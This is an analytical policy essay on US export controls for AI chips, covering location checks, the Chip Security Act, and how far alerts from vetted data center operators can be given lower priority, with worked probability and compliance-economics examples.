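# Trusted-operator tiers for AI chip tracking: when alerts from vetted data centers can be given lower priority

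## Alerts from tracked AI chips and the idea of a trusted operator

The United States restricts exports of the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI), above all to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, licenses these exports and enforces the rules. The controls stem from a fear that such chips would strengthen China's armed forces, cyberattacks and industry. Newsday reported that a group of Democratic senators made this argument in early 2026 against selling China the H200, an older chip from Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips.

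Diversion means moving a controlled chip to a place or user that its export authorization does not allow. For example, a company in a permitted country might buy servers for its own data center, then quietly ship them to China. *The Chip Security Act*, a brief from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that campaigns for location checks, estimates that 140,000 chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion were diverted to China in 2024. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, once denied there was any evidence of diversion, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. At a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, he acknowledged that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, as Faisal reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

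To catch diversion, a government has to know where chips are after they leave the country, and any system that checks this on a large scale will raise many false alarms. To manage these, the government could vet and audit the big data center operators, then review alerts from their fleets later or less often than alerts from everyone else. No government appears to have adopted or formally proposed this, but parts of it exist in US export rules and in a bill now close to passage.

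### Three ways to check where a chip is

A location check is any means of confirming where an exported chip is. The method that gets the most attention is a timed signal, or "ping". The chip exchanges a message with a "landmark", a server whose position is known, and software times the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, so a round trip of *t* seconds puts the chip at most *ct*/2 from the landmark, where *c* is the speed of light. A one-millisecond round trip gives a limit of about 150 kilometers, or closer to 100 in practice, because light travels more slowly in optical fiber. Each landmark therefore defines a circle around itself, and the chip must be in the area where the circles overlap.

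With a dozen or more landmarks, the median accuracy is about 60 miles, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favors the method. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the best case at about 20 miles, as relayed in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Either level of accuracy is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not two data centers in the same city.

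An operator can make a chip look farther away than it is by delaying its replies, but nobody can make a signal arrive early. To make a distant chip look near, a smuggler would need a nearby device to answer in its place, which means extracting or misusing the secret key that identifies the chip. That is hard but may not stop everyone. The news site Tech Times, cited by Voltgrid News, warned that an adversary with ample resources could fake a permitted location.

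A much cheaper check is for the operator to state that all its chips are accounted for. This works at "air-gapped" sites, which have no connection to outside networks and so cannot answer a ping. The statement's value depends on the operator's honesty and bookkeeping.

In an on-site count, someone compares the serial numbers in the racks with a list. This gives good evidence about that day only, and it takes the most labor. The blogger Laiba Rehman rightly argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that inspectors have to come at random or at very short notice, because an operator with warning could rearrange the evidence, for example by borrowing servers to fill the gaps left by missing chips.

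### Why honest fleets raise alerts

An alert records that a chip failed a location check, gave an unusual result or stopped responding. Smuggling a chip to a buyer would cause an alert, but so would a lot of ordinary maintenance.

A broken chip stops responding, and if the operator returns it to the manufacturer, it may next respond from a workshop in another country. Spares are stored without power, sometimes for months. Operators switch off whole racks to service the cooling or because demand is low. When technicians move servers between halls on one campus, the distance is far too short for a timed signal to detect, but a physical count will find serial numbers where the list shows none. Network congestion or a longer route adds delay, which can only widen the circle around a landmark within which the chip could be, so a chip that has not moved may look as though it could be across a border.

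Public figures on how often all this happens in a tracked fleet are lacking, and they would matter a great deal. Suppose, for illustration, that one chip in a thousand is silent on any given day for an innocent reason. A fleet of 100,000 chips would then have 100 silent chips a day even with no diversion, and anyone looking for a stolen batch of a few dozen would have to tell it apart from those.

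Most innocent alerts can be explained by a repair ticket, shipping record or maintenance log, but the operator keeps those records. An official who clears an alert by reading them is still relying on the operator's word. The idea of a trusted operator comes from this reliance. If officials must rely on what operators tell them, it seems natural to find out beforehand which operators can be trusted.

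### Operators, owners and tenants

The word "operator" can be ambiguous because up to three companies may be involved with one chip. The operator runs the data center, the owner holds title to the chips, and the tenant rents computing power or floor space.

Tenants differ in how close they get to the hardware. A cloud customer rents time on machines that the operator owns or leases, uses them over a network, and may never learn which building they are in. A colocation tenant rents space, electricity and cooling for its own servers, and its staff may be able to remove them. Vetting the operator does much less to prevent diversion in that case, unless the operator also controls what leaves the building.

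Cloud customers raise a different concern, because a location check cannot show who is using a chip. A Chinese company can remotely use a chip in Malaysia that stays at its licensed location. This concern applies especially to "neoclouds", young companies whose main business is renting out AI chips.

### Permission to buy and priority of alerts

A trusted tier is a class of vetted companies that gets lighter treatment in return for meeting set standards. The term covers two quite different kinds of lighter treatment.

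A permission tier makes it easier to obtain chips. US law has had one for data centers under the validated end user (VEU) program, which lets an approved company receive listed items without a separate license for each shipment. BIS updated the data center version of the program in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). An alert tier would work after delivery, applying an alert discount that lowers an alert's priority because of who the operator is. The most similar programs in operation are customs trusted-trader schemes, such as the US Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (C-TPAT) and the Authorized Economic Operator (AEO) status that many other countries grant. Nvidia includes C-TPAT and India's AEO program among its compliance offerings in *Security and Compliance*.

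Mistakes in the two tiers have different consequences. If BIS grants permission to buy chips to the wrong company, a bad operator gets them, but later location checks may still expose it. Giving the wrong company's alerts lower priority weakens those checks. A company's fitness to buy chips is therefore not enough to justify investigating more slowly when some of those chips stop responding.

Companies have an obvious reason to want either one. In November 2026 BIS began to require licenses for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the server maker International Computer Concepts, complained that honest customers who had already passed screening and background checks now faced another layer of compliance, as Martin reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). He said his company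 would gladly adopt tracking software if it helped those customers get approval.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of location check for AI chips that leave the United States. Two Republicans, Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, introduced it in 2025 with bipartisan support, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. By July, Senate negotiators planned to add it to the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, along with two other bills on chips and chipmaking equipment, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks. The Chinese embassy in Washington objected that such measures would disrupt global supply chains, Chow reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026).

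House and Senate leaders have since agreed to include all three. Faisal reported that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee and the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, signed off on December 3. Negotiators expected to release the defense bill within days. The Chip Security Act is therefore very likely to become law, though its final wording may differ from earlier drafts.

Huizenga offered a full text in June 2026 as an amendment to the House defense bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. It would give the Secretary of Commerce a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips abroad, one that can reliably verify whether a chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern". That phrase covers countries under a US arms embargo, China among them, and any others the Secretary adds. The mechanisms on the menu are:

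- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic attestations that all chips are accounted for, from a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary, or an entity that the Secretary determines to be reliable;
- ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server;
- other mechanisms, or combinations, that the Secretary finds can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

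The Secretary chooses among these mechanisms and may require different ones for different regions and parties, depending on the risk of diversion. The June text therefore allows lighter checks for some classes of user. For example, an American cloud company might submit a statement every few months, while a small foreign competitor might have to answer pings throughout the day.

The group of companies allowed to self-certify has also grown since July 2025, when the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* limited it to US-headquartered companies and their subsidiaries. The June text adds entities that the Secretary finds "reliable". An American company must verifiably certify that it keeps continuous and secure control over the operation, repair and disposal of its chips, but the text oddly attaches no such condition to an entity that qualifies only as reliable. Commerce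 could add one by regulation, but the bill would not require it.

This changes which check a company faces, and so how many alerts its fleet can produce. It is still not an alert tier, because it doesn't rank the alerts that come in. But it could have a similar effect on enforcement, since an operator that reports quarterly gives officials nothing to look at between reports.

The reporting provisions matter more for the volume of alerts. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill as first introduced would have required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorized use. Later versions set a far lower threshold. Companies would have to inform BIS whenever a mechanism *fails to confirm* that a chip has not gone astray, so a dead network card could trigger a report. The March and June versions both allow a reasonable time to verify or repair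 the mechanism first, which should keep many short faults from being reported. In the March text, which Rehman quotes, Commerce's final rule "includes" a reporting requirement, but in the June text it "may include" one, so the duty might not exist at all.

Neither version ranks the reports by who sends them, but an alert tier would probably not need a statute. BIS could decide to open some reports before others, and outsiders might never know.

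### Industry's objection and Nvidia's own software

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Nvidia seems to have said otherwise in private. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said the company's representatives told him in technical discussions that tracking was of course feasible, but put nothing in writing. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says working prototypes already run on Nvidia's H100 chips. It calls the trade associations' position a Catch-22 because they asked for validation at global scale before any mandate but oppose the deployment that would provide it.

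The supporters have the stronger argument on whether chip tracking is feasible at all. But a prototype can show that a ping locates a chip without showing how many false alarms a million chips would raise, so it was reasonable to request large-scale testing to find out.

Another objection is that compulsory location features could create new security weaknesses in the systems that use the chips, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law warned. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips should have no kill switches or backdoors, as Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported. Under the June text of the bill, nothing in the act may be "construed to direct" the Secretary to require a kill switch or to undermine a chip's cybersecurity. This clause limits what the act compels but does not prohibit anyone from building such a feature, so supporters overstate at least this version when they answer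 that the bill forbids them. The text also rules out reading the act as a mandate for physical changes to hardware, which suggests a software approach.

Nvidia already has such software. Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service it announced in December 2025, now covers more than 100,000 data center chips. It estimates location from server data and signal delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the service, and that its own staff would keep checking chips at customers' sites. So Nvidia has begun to sort operators into classes before the government has. It sorts them by nationality and type of business, and has published no test of conduct.

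Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start, which chip models it will cover, or what happens to an operator that refuses. Fleet Intelligence relies on attestation, in this case a report that the chip signs cryptographically. Voltgrid News reported that Nvidia supports this only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, which leaves out the older H100 and H200. Operators can use the data to answer BIS audits, but Nvidia has not said whether BIS will see anything between audits, including the alerts.

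## How far a good record should lower the priority of an alert

An official who opens an alert already knows who runs the data center, and diversion is surely rarer at some companies than at others. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how to combine that background with the alert. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

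odds of diversion after the alert = odds of diversion before the alert × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a given alert is the chance that a diverted chip would raise it, divided by the chance that a chip still in its rack would raise it. Suppose a diverted chip always stops reporting, and one chip in a thousand stops reporting for an innocent reason in any given week. An alert that a chip has stopped reporting then has a likelihood ratio of 1,000.

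Vetting, audits and a clean record can lower the odds of wrongdoing before an alert, but they don't change how strong the alert is as evidence. A week of silence multiplies the odds by 1,000 whether the operator is a famous American cloud company or an obscure reseller, provided innocent faults are equally common at both.

If a well-run operator is no more honest than a sloppy one, its good maintenance is a reason to give each of its alerts higher priority. Suppose only one in 10,000 of the cloud company's chips falls silent each week for an innocent reason. Silence then has a likelihood ratio of 10,000, so each alert deserves more attention than the same alert from a sloppy operator. The well-run company still benefits, because it has a tenth as many alerts to explain as the sloppy one.

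An operator's explanation for an alert, such as a repair ticket, also lowers the estimated odds of diversion only to the extent that a smuggler would have trouble producing it. A manufacturer's receipt with the chip's serial number is therefore much stronger evidence than a line in the operator's maintenance log.

### An example with two fleets

In this example with invented figures, a vetted operator has 200,000 tracked chips and an unvetted one has 2,000. Ordinary faults cause one alert per 1,000 chip-weeks in both fleets, where a chip-week is one chip tracked for one week. Diversion causes one alert per 10 million chip-weeks in the vetted fleet and one per 100,000 in the unvetted fleet.

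| | Vetted fleet | Unvetted fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 200,000 | 2,000 |
| Harmless alerts per week | 200 | 2 |
| Real alerts per week | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Odds that a given alert is real | 1 to 10,000 | 1 to 100 |

An alert from the vetted fleet is about 100 times less likely to be real than one from the small fleet, so an official with time for only two alerts a week should open the two from the small fleet. But the vetted fleet is also 100 times larger, so each fleet produces 0.02 real alerts a week, or about one a year. Officials who ignored the vetted fleet would miss half of the real alerts.

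The vetted fleet raises about 10,400 alerts a year. At an hour each, checking them would occupy five full-time officials, who could expect to find one real case. The unvetted fleet's one real case is among 104 alerts. This is a good reason to check the unvetted fleet's alerts first, but whether to check the others depends on how much a diverted chip harms the public and how much an official costs the government.

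The kind of alert can easily matter more than the operator's record. Suppose a chip replies to a landmark server in China faster than any signal could travel from its licensed site. Innocent causes, such as an error in the landmark's recorded position, might produce this alert once per million chip-weeks. If diversion produced it as often as it produces other alerts, the odds of diversion in the vetted fleet would be 1 to 10. Even after fully accounting for the operator's good record, those odds are ten times higher than for an ordinary alert from the unvetted fleet.

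A slow reply is much weaker evidence, because delay has causes other than distance. As *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes, a slow reply does not even show that the chip is outside a forbidden region. It would be sensible to rank alerts by type before considering the operator.

Floods of harmless alerts are a familiar problem in computer security. Stefan Axelsson showed in 2000 that when intrusions are very rare, even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that the field still has no clear idea how low a false alarm rate has to be. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements from a working security center that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01 percent were true attacks, the same proportion as in the hypothetical vetted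 fleet. Almost half were correct detections of activity that had a legitimate business reason, much like a chip that goes silent because it is being repaired.

Security staff often write exclusions, which are permanent exceptions that stop a rule from raising alerts on activity they believe to be harmless. According to *The Exclusion Ratchet*, these exclusions accumulate and persist. A good record should therefore change only the order in which officials read an operator's alerts. The software should still record all of them, so that officials can go back to them if the operator's reputation changes.

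### How realistic is the harmless rate?

Of the rates in the example, only the harmless one has anything published to compare it with. Companies that train large AI models report how often faults interrupt their work:

- *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day in a job on about 32,000 chips. With eight chips to a server, that is about 2 per 1,000 chips a week.
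- *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) counted 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 504 chips, or about 4 per 1,000 chips a week. It also cites Meta's 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 chips, which works out at a little over 3.

Many of these interruptions would never become alerts. Some come from software bugs, and a server that restarts within minutes would probably answer its next location check. At the other extreme, chips physically leave the rack. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 chips in which staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year, or roughly one chip a week for every 11,000.

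The hypothetical rate of one per 1,000 falls between these extremes. A real system's rate will depend mostly on how long a chip may stay silent before the system raises an alert. Even at the low replacement rate, an operator with 200,000 chips would remove 900 a year for legitimate reasons, creating enough paperwork to hide a theft.

### Checking in proportion to the square root of risk

*Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*, a 2023 working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed random inspections of exported chips. It suggested that officials could inspect chips at trusted cloud providers "much less frequently" than others. A result about airport screening gives one way to decide how much less often.

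*Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (2009), by William Press of the University of Texas, models the search for a single offender in a large population. Each person has their own probability *p* of being the offender and *q* of being selected at each check. The screeners keep no record of whom they have cleared, so if a person is the offender, catching them takes 1/*q* checks on average. The expected length of the search is therefore the sum of *p*/*q* over everyone. With a fixed total amount of checking, this sum is smallest when *p*/*q*² is the same for every person, which means that *q* is proportional to the square root of *p*.

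A group 100 times safer should therefore get a tenth as many checks per person. Checking in direct proportion to risk takes, on average, exactly as long to find an offender as checking at random, because it "keeps retesting the same innocent individuals" who happen to look risky.

Suppose one chip is missing from the two invented fleets and is equally likely to have come from either. Checking at random, or in proportion to risk, would take 202,000 checks on average to find it. The square-root rule would take about 121,000. It checks each vetted chip a tenth as often as each unvetted one, but because there are 100 times as many vetted chips, 10 of every 11 checks still go to the vetted fleet.

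Meng (2012), in *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports*, points out an error in this result. When screeners can check many people at once, the formula can give a probability above one. The corrected version caps the probability at one and spreads the remaining checks over everyone else. With two groups and enough staff, this means checking everyone in the risky group and spreading the remaining checks evenly over the safe group.

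In the invented example, officials would need enough staff to investigate 22 alerts a week. They would investigate both alerts from the unvetted fleet and a random 20 of the 200 from the vetted fleet. They would catch a real alert 55 percent of the time, assuming they always recognize one when they investigate it.

Meng also objected to the goal, arguing that a terrorist boards a plane once, so screeners should maximize the chance of stopping them that time. The best way to do this is to check the riskiest people first until the checks run out. In his example of 880 people and 220 checks, the offender escapes 75 percent of the time under random checks, 34 percent under the square-root rule and 15 percent under strict ranking.

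Chip alerts fall somewhere between the two settings. A chip that has left for China keeps failing its checks, so an official who skips the alert this week can investigate it next week. The square-root rule therefore works well if the aim is to expose a dishonest operator eventually. But Meng's ranking is better for stopping a shipment before it crosses a border, because officials may have only one chance to do so.

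Press's assumption that searchers don't remember past checks fits chip tracking badly, since any competent agency would record which chips it had checked. If no chips moved during the search, officials could check each chip once, starting with the unvetted fleet and then moving to the vetted one, and find the missing chip after about 51,500 checks. But a chip present in January can be gone in February. Seth Breidbart made the general point in a comment on *Racial Profiling No Better than Random Screening*, a 2009 post on a security blog, that passing a check should lower the estimated risk without reducing it to zero. For chips, the estimate should then rise again as the check gets older.

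Press also considered checks that can miss the offender. If a check recognizes the offender with probability *s*, the best rate of checking is proportional to the square root of *p*/*s*, so a group in which checks succeed a quarter as often should be checked twice as often. If officials clear trusted operators' alerts by reading the operators' own records, each check is less likely to uncover a fraud, so officials should lower the priority of those alerts by less.

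Both authors treat the risks as known and fixed. Neither formula accounts for the possibility that an operator who knows checks will be lighter will behave differently. Meng said a realistic model would need to include such gaming.

The square-root rule is still a useful guide to how much to discount an alert. It shows that a large difference in risk can justify a much smaller difference in attention. But ranking by the odds is a better way to choose which urgent alerts to open first.

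### What a clean audit count proves

An audit can supply direct evidence of whether chips are missing. Suppose an auditor picks *n* chips at random from the operator's list, looks for each one, and finds them all. If a share *f* of the fleet were missing, the chance of this clean result would be about (1 − *f*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 percent when *f* is roughly 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. After a clean sample of 300 chips, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that less than 1 percent of the fleet is missing.

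Now suppose the auditor wants to rule out the loss of 758 chips from the fleet of 200,000. That is about 1.5 times the 504 chips used to train a language model in *From Detection to Recovery*. The loss would be 0.379 percent of the fleet, and 3 divided by 0.00379 is about 790. An auditor who checks 790 randomly chosen chips and finds every one can therefore rule out a loss of that size with 95 percent confidence. CNAS used the same logic to calculate that 229 inspections would give 90 percent confidence that smugglers had not taken 10,000 chips from a worldwide stock of a million.

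So a modest sample can rule out a large theft, but ruling out a small one takes a much larger sample. Ruling out 20 missing chips in the same fleet would take a sample of about 28,000, and ruling out a single missing chip would take 190,000.

This limits how far an audit can justify lowering an alert's priority. If 758 chips left the vetted fleet over a year and each raised one alert, the rate would be about 7 per 100,000 chip-weeks, seven times the rate in the example's unvetted fleet. A clean count of 790 chips could therefore come from a vetted operator that is considerably worse than the unvetted one. The belief that the vetted operator is 100 times safer would have to rest on other evidence, such as its ownership, its finances or how much it stands to lose.

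Using clean audits to justify lighter ones also risks circularity. If the next audit checks a tenth as many chips, a clean result from those 79 chips would rule out only losses of about 7,600 chips or more.

The calculation also depends on how the auditor chooses and examines the chips. Thieves are likely to take whole servers or racks, but this doesn't reduce the chance of detection if the auditor selects individual chips at random. *Assessment of Sample Size Calculations Used in Aquaculture by Simulation Techniques* tested the equivalent problem of finding infected fish, and the standard formula still worked when the cases were clustered. Counting complete racks would save time but could easily miss the theft. If each rack holds 72 chips, 11 racks contain 792 chips, which would be a large enough sample if the auditor had chosen them individually. But if the 758 missing chips came from 10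 or 11 complete racks out of nearly 2,800, the auditor would have only about a 4 percent chance of choosing one of those racks.

Operators can also show inspectors fakes. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment alleging that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro showed inspectors non-working replica servers with copied serial-number stickers. If an auditor would recognize such a replica only half the time, the sample has to double to about 1,580. They recommend testing that the equipment works, and suggest having powered-on chips confirm their identity cryptographically. They also propose ordering an operator to send randomly chosen chips to a US embassy or trade office within a day or two, where staff would detect a replica if they examined it properly.

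### When many chips fall silent together

Repeated alerts can be much stronger evidence than a single one, but only if they have separate causes. *5G CATS* (2026), a design for checking a chip's location over a mobile network, evaluates a chip's misses as a series because any time limit for replies will reject a few from chips that are where they should be. If a correctly located chip missed one check in a hundred by chance, it would miss three in a row only once in a million tries.

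A faulty network card could also make a chip miss three checks in a row, in which case the second and third misses add almost no evidence that the chip is gone. *AIReSim* (2026), a simulator of failures in AI clusters, distinguishes random failures from systematic ones, which keep affecting the same servers. The operator's repair history can help officials tell a defective server from a missing one, but they again have to trust that history.

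The same problem arises when a whole rack stops reporting. A single power fault can cause all 72 alerts, so treating them as independent would wrongly make theft look almost certain. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that several power events made its developers' entire fleet unusable. Applying the discount to each alert separately is just as wrong, since it would put 72 related alerts at the bottom of the queue.

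Officials should instead treat the rack as one event. Suppose, again with invented figures, that smugglers take only whole racks, and that each week ordinary faults silence one rack in 10,000 for longer than a repair should take. The vetted fleet's real alerts would still average 0.02 a week, but they would arrive 72 at a time. The odds that a silent rack is a theft would then be 1 to 1,000. But one visit would check all 72 chips, so it would uncover 0.072 diverted chips on average, compared with 0.01 for an ordinary alert from the unvetted fleet. The silent rack should therefore come first, despite the operator's good record.

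Officials can often test an innocent explanation for an alert without relying on the operator. A power company can confirm an outage, and tenants will know whether they lost service. If the neighboring racks come back online and one does not, the outage no longer explains why that rack is still offline.

Shared management is another, less visible reason that the risks of chips in one fleet are linked. An average rate of one diversion alert per 10 million chip-weeks could mean either that every vetted operator occasionally loses a chip, or that 99 operators in 100 lose none while one loses chips at the unvetted rate. In the second case, a single confirmed diversion would identify the bad operator, and the discount should end at once for every other alert from its fleet.

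### The rates nobody has measured

All of these calculations need diversion rates for vetted and unvetted operators, and nobody has measured either. The best estimates cover smuggling as a whole. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved computing power equal to that of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China through 2025. The range is wide largely because nobody knows what share of diversion has been discovered. Epoch AI assumed a share between 10 and 80 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

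Enforcement records won't reliably show how often vetted operators divert chips if officials look mainly where they already expect trouble. If officials seldom open alerts from vetted fleets, they will find few diversions there, and the fleets will seem to deserve their status whether or not they do. Police data have the same defect, which *Fair and Effective Policing for Neighborhood Safety* tries to correct for in records of which drivers officers chose to search. Customs agencies that lower the risk scores of trusted traders have to guard against the same mistake.

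The remedy is to investigate a random sample of alerts from vetted fleets as thoroughly as alerts from unvetted operators. By the rule of three, officials would need to investigate 3,000 of these alerts and find no real diversions to be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 is real. That is 15 weeks of alerts from the hypothetical vetted fleet. If one in 100 alerts from unvetted operators is real, this result would support giving the vetted fleet's alerts a tenth of the priority. Giving them a hundredth would require 30,000 alerts with no diversions, or almost three years' worth. Even if the fleet's true rate were one in 10,000, low enough to justify that reduction, officials would probably find about three diversions among the 30,000 and need to investigate still more alerts to establish the rate.

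## Whether the threat of losing trusted status keeps operators honest

An operator that knows officials will read its alerts late has more reason to cheat. But if trusted status is valuable, a company may behave well to keep it, and the case for a trusted tier depends on this effect.

Economists call this conditional enforcement, because regulators treat a firm more or less strictly depending on its record. The theory grew out of a puzzle about fines. In the standard model, a firm obeys a rule only if obeying costs no more than the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, so a large enough fine would deter anyone. But Heyes (2000) explains in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, a survey of the field, that statutes often cap fines, severe fines that are rarely imposed look unfair, and no firm can pay more than it owns.

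American factories complied with pollution rules most of the time, even though penalties were rare and small. Heyes cites Connecticut, where officials recorded about 800 violations in an average year, imposed penalties for 21 of them and charged $221 on average.

### Fewer inspections as a reward

*Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Harrington, 1988) offers an explanation for how regulators get more compliance than the fine alone would produce. They inspect firms in a lenient group rarely and fine them lightly, and they inspect firms in a strict group more often and fine them more heavily. If they catch a firm cheating in the lenient group, they move it to the strict one. A firm that passes an inspection in the strict group has a chance of returning, so it complies partly to avoid the fine and partly to get back into the lenient group.

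In *Avoiding tax avoidance* (1984), the economist Joseph Greenberg designed a tax audit scheme with three groups. Taxpayers caught cheating in group one move to group two, and those caught in group two move to group three, where they stay permanently and are audited every time. Auditors rarely check group two, but its members stay honest because they fear being moved to group three. If an audit finds a member of group two honest, that taxpayer returns to group one. Because these audits are rare, most taxpayers are in group two at any time, and the scheme can push evasion as low as the government likes on a fixed budget.

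Greenberg's scheme depends on auditors never mistaking an honest taxpayer for a cheat. If they sometimes do, everyone eventually ends up in group three, as Cason and Gangadharan (2006) point out in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*. In chip tracking, harmless alerts vastly outnumber real ones, so permanent expulsion should require proof of diversion. Unexplained alerts, even many of them, should lead only to closer checks.

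In Harrington's model, firms that can comply cheaply always do, and firms that would find it very expensive never do. Those in between cheat while they are in the lenient group, then comply in the strict group until regulators move them back. They comply partly to regain the chance to cheat at low risk. A trusted tier that offered operators little besides lighter checks could have the same result. To keep operators honest while they hold trusted status, the tier has to offer something that a company with no intention of cheating would value, such as faster access to chips.

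Raymond (1999) showed that the results of Harrington's model need not hold when firms differ and regulators don't know their costs. BIS would be in that position, since it can't see what a smuggler has offered a particular operator. High compliance despite low fines also doesn't prove that firms comply because they fear the strict group. Heyes and Rickman, in *Regulatory dealing*, suggest another explanation, which is that regulators tolerate some violations in exchange for better behavior elsewhere.

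### The compliance condition

A simple formula shows how much a trusted status has to be worth. Let *G* be an operator's gain from diverting chips and *p* the chance that officials detect it. If they do, the operator pays a fine *F*. With probability *r*, officials also withdraw its trusted status, which is worth *V* to the company. The expected cost of diversion is then *p* times (*F* + *rV*), and a company that cares only about money will comply if

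*G* < *p*(*F* + *rV*)

In a hypothetical case, diversion would earn the operator $20 million, the chance of detection is 5 percent and the fine is $5 million. To be deterred, the operator must stand to lose more than $400 million if caught ($20 million divided by 5 percent). The fine accounts for $5 million, so trusted status must be worth more than $395 million if officials are certain to withdraw it, and more than $3.95 billion if the chance of withdrawal is one in ten.

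| Chance of detection | Status must be worth more than, if withdrawal is certain | Status must be worth more than, if withdrawal happens one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $35 million | $350 million |
| 5% | $395 million | $3.95 billion |
| 1% | $1.995 billion | $19.95 billion |

The formula assumes that the operator keeps its gain even when caught. At a 5 percent chance of detection, confiscating the $20 million would lower the $395 million only to $375 million.

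Lower alert priority alone would not make trusted status worth that much. The vetted fleet in the earlier example raised about 10,400 alerts a year. If lower priority saved an honest operator an hour of staff time per alert, at $100 an hour, it would be worth about $1 million a year, or a present value of roughly $10 million at a 10 percent discount rate. An operator that planned to divert chips would value lower priority far more. So the threat has to include losing something that honest companies badly want to keep, and the obvious candidate is permission to buy chips.

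The value of trusted status also depends on how long the company expects to keep it. At the same discount rate, a status that earns $40 million a year is worth $400 million if it lasts forever, which just satisfies the condition. If the owners expect to sell the company in two years, or expect the government to end the program by then, it is worth about $70 million. An operator close to bankruptcy may value it at almost nothing. Vetting a company's finances only at admission could miss a later decline, so officials should reduce the alert discount when an operator gets into financial trouble.

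### How an alert discount weakens the threat

The operator could ship out a large batch of chips and explain why they had stopped reporting by claiming that it had closed a hall for refitting. If officials always investigated such claims and caught half of the false ones, the chance of detection would be 50 percent. If they investigated only one claim in ten from trusted operators, it would be 5 percent. Trusted status would then have to be worth $395 million instead of $35 million to deter the same theft.

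If alerts stay open, the discount mainly delays detection. When officials have a one-in-ten chance of investigating an alert each week, the chance that they investigate it within half a year is 94 percent. The discount lowers the chance of detection much more if officials accept the operator's explanation and close the alert, or if unread alerts expire.

The condition implies that the lowest chance of detection that still deters diversion is *G* divided by (*F* + *rV*). In the invented case, that minimum is about 2 percent if the status is worth $1 billion and an operator caught diverting chips is certain to lose it. If full checks would catch half of all thefts, officials could safely investigate one claim in 25. If they would withdraw the status only one time in ten, the minimum rises to 19 percent, and they would have to investigate more than one claim in three. How far officials can safely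 reduce checks on an operator therefore depends heavily on how likely the government is to withdraw its status.

If a government wants to read fewer alerts, random audits can make up for much of the lost attention. If 1,000 chips were missing from a fleet of 200,000, an auditor who looked for 790 randomly chosen chips would have a 98 percent chance of finding at least one missing. Trusted status would then need to be worth only about $15 million to keep the operator honest, if withdrawal were certain. This assumes that the visit is a surprise, that the auditor would recognize a fake and that officials follow up on a single missing chip.

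### Operators too important to expel

The largest operators probably have the most to lose from expulsion, but they are also the hardest to expel. Their tenants may include hospitals, banks and government agencies, and their host countries may be allies. Officials who approved the operator would have to admit a mistake. Once a diversion has happened, expulsion can't bring the chips back, so officials are tempted to settle for a fine and a promise. An operator that foresees this will treat the threat as weak, even if it would lose a lot by being expelled.

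Companies can also contest regulators' decisions. William Reilly, a former head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), said that affected parties challenged four out of five of his decisions in court. Heyes describes models in which a larger penalty leads firms to spend more on lawyers, sometimes so much more that violations increase. An operator that stood to lose billions of dollars from expulsion would surely spend heavily on lawyers too.

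A smaller penalty can deter just as well if officials will use it. A freeze on new chip deliveries that costs the operator $400 million, imposed after every proven diversion, has the same expected cost as a $4 billion expulsion imposed after one in ten. Officials could more easily stop giving the operator's alerts lower priority, because no tenant would lose service. This would place little burden on an honest operator but immediately raise the chance of catching the next diversion.

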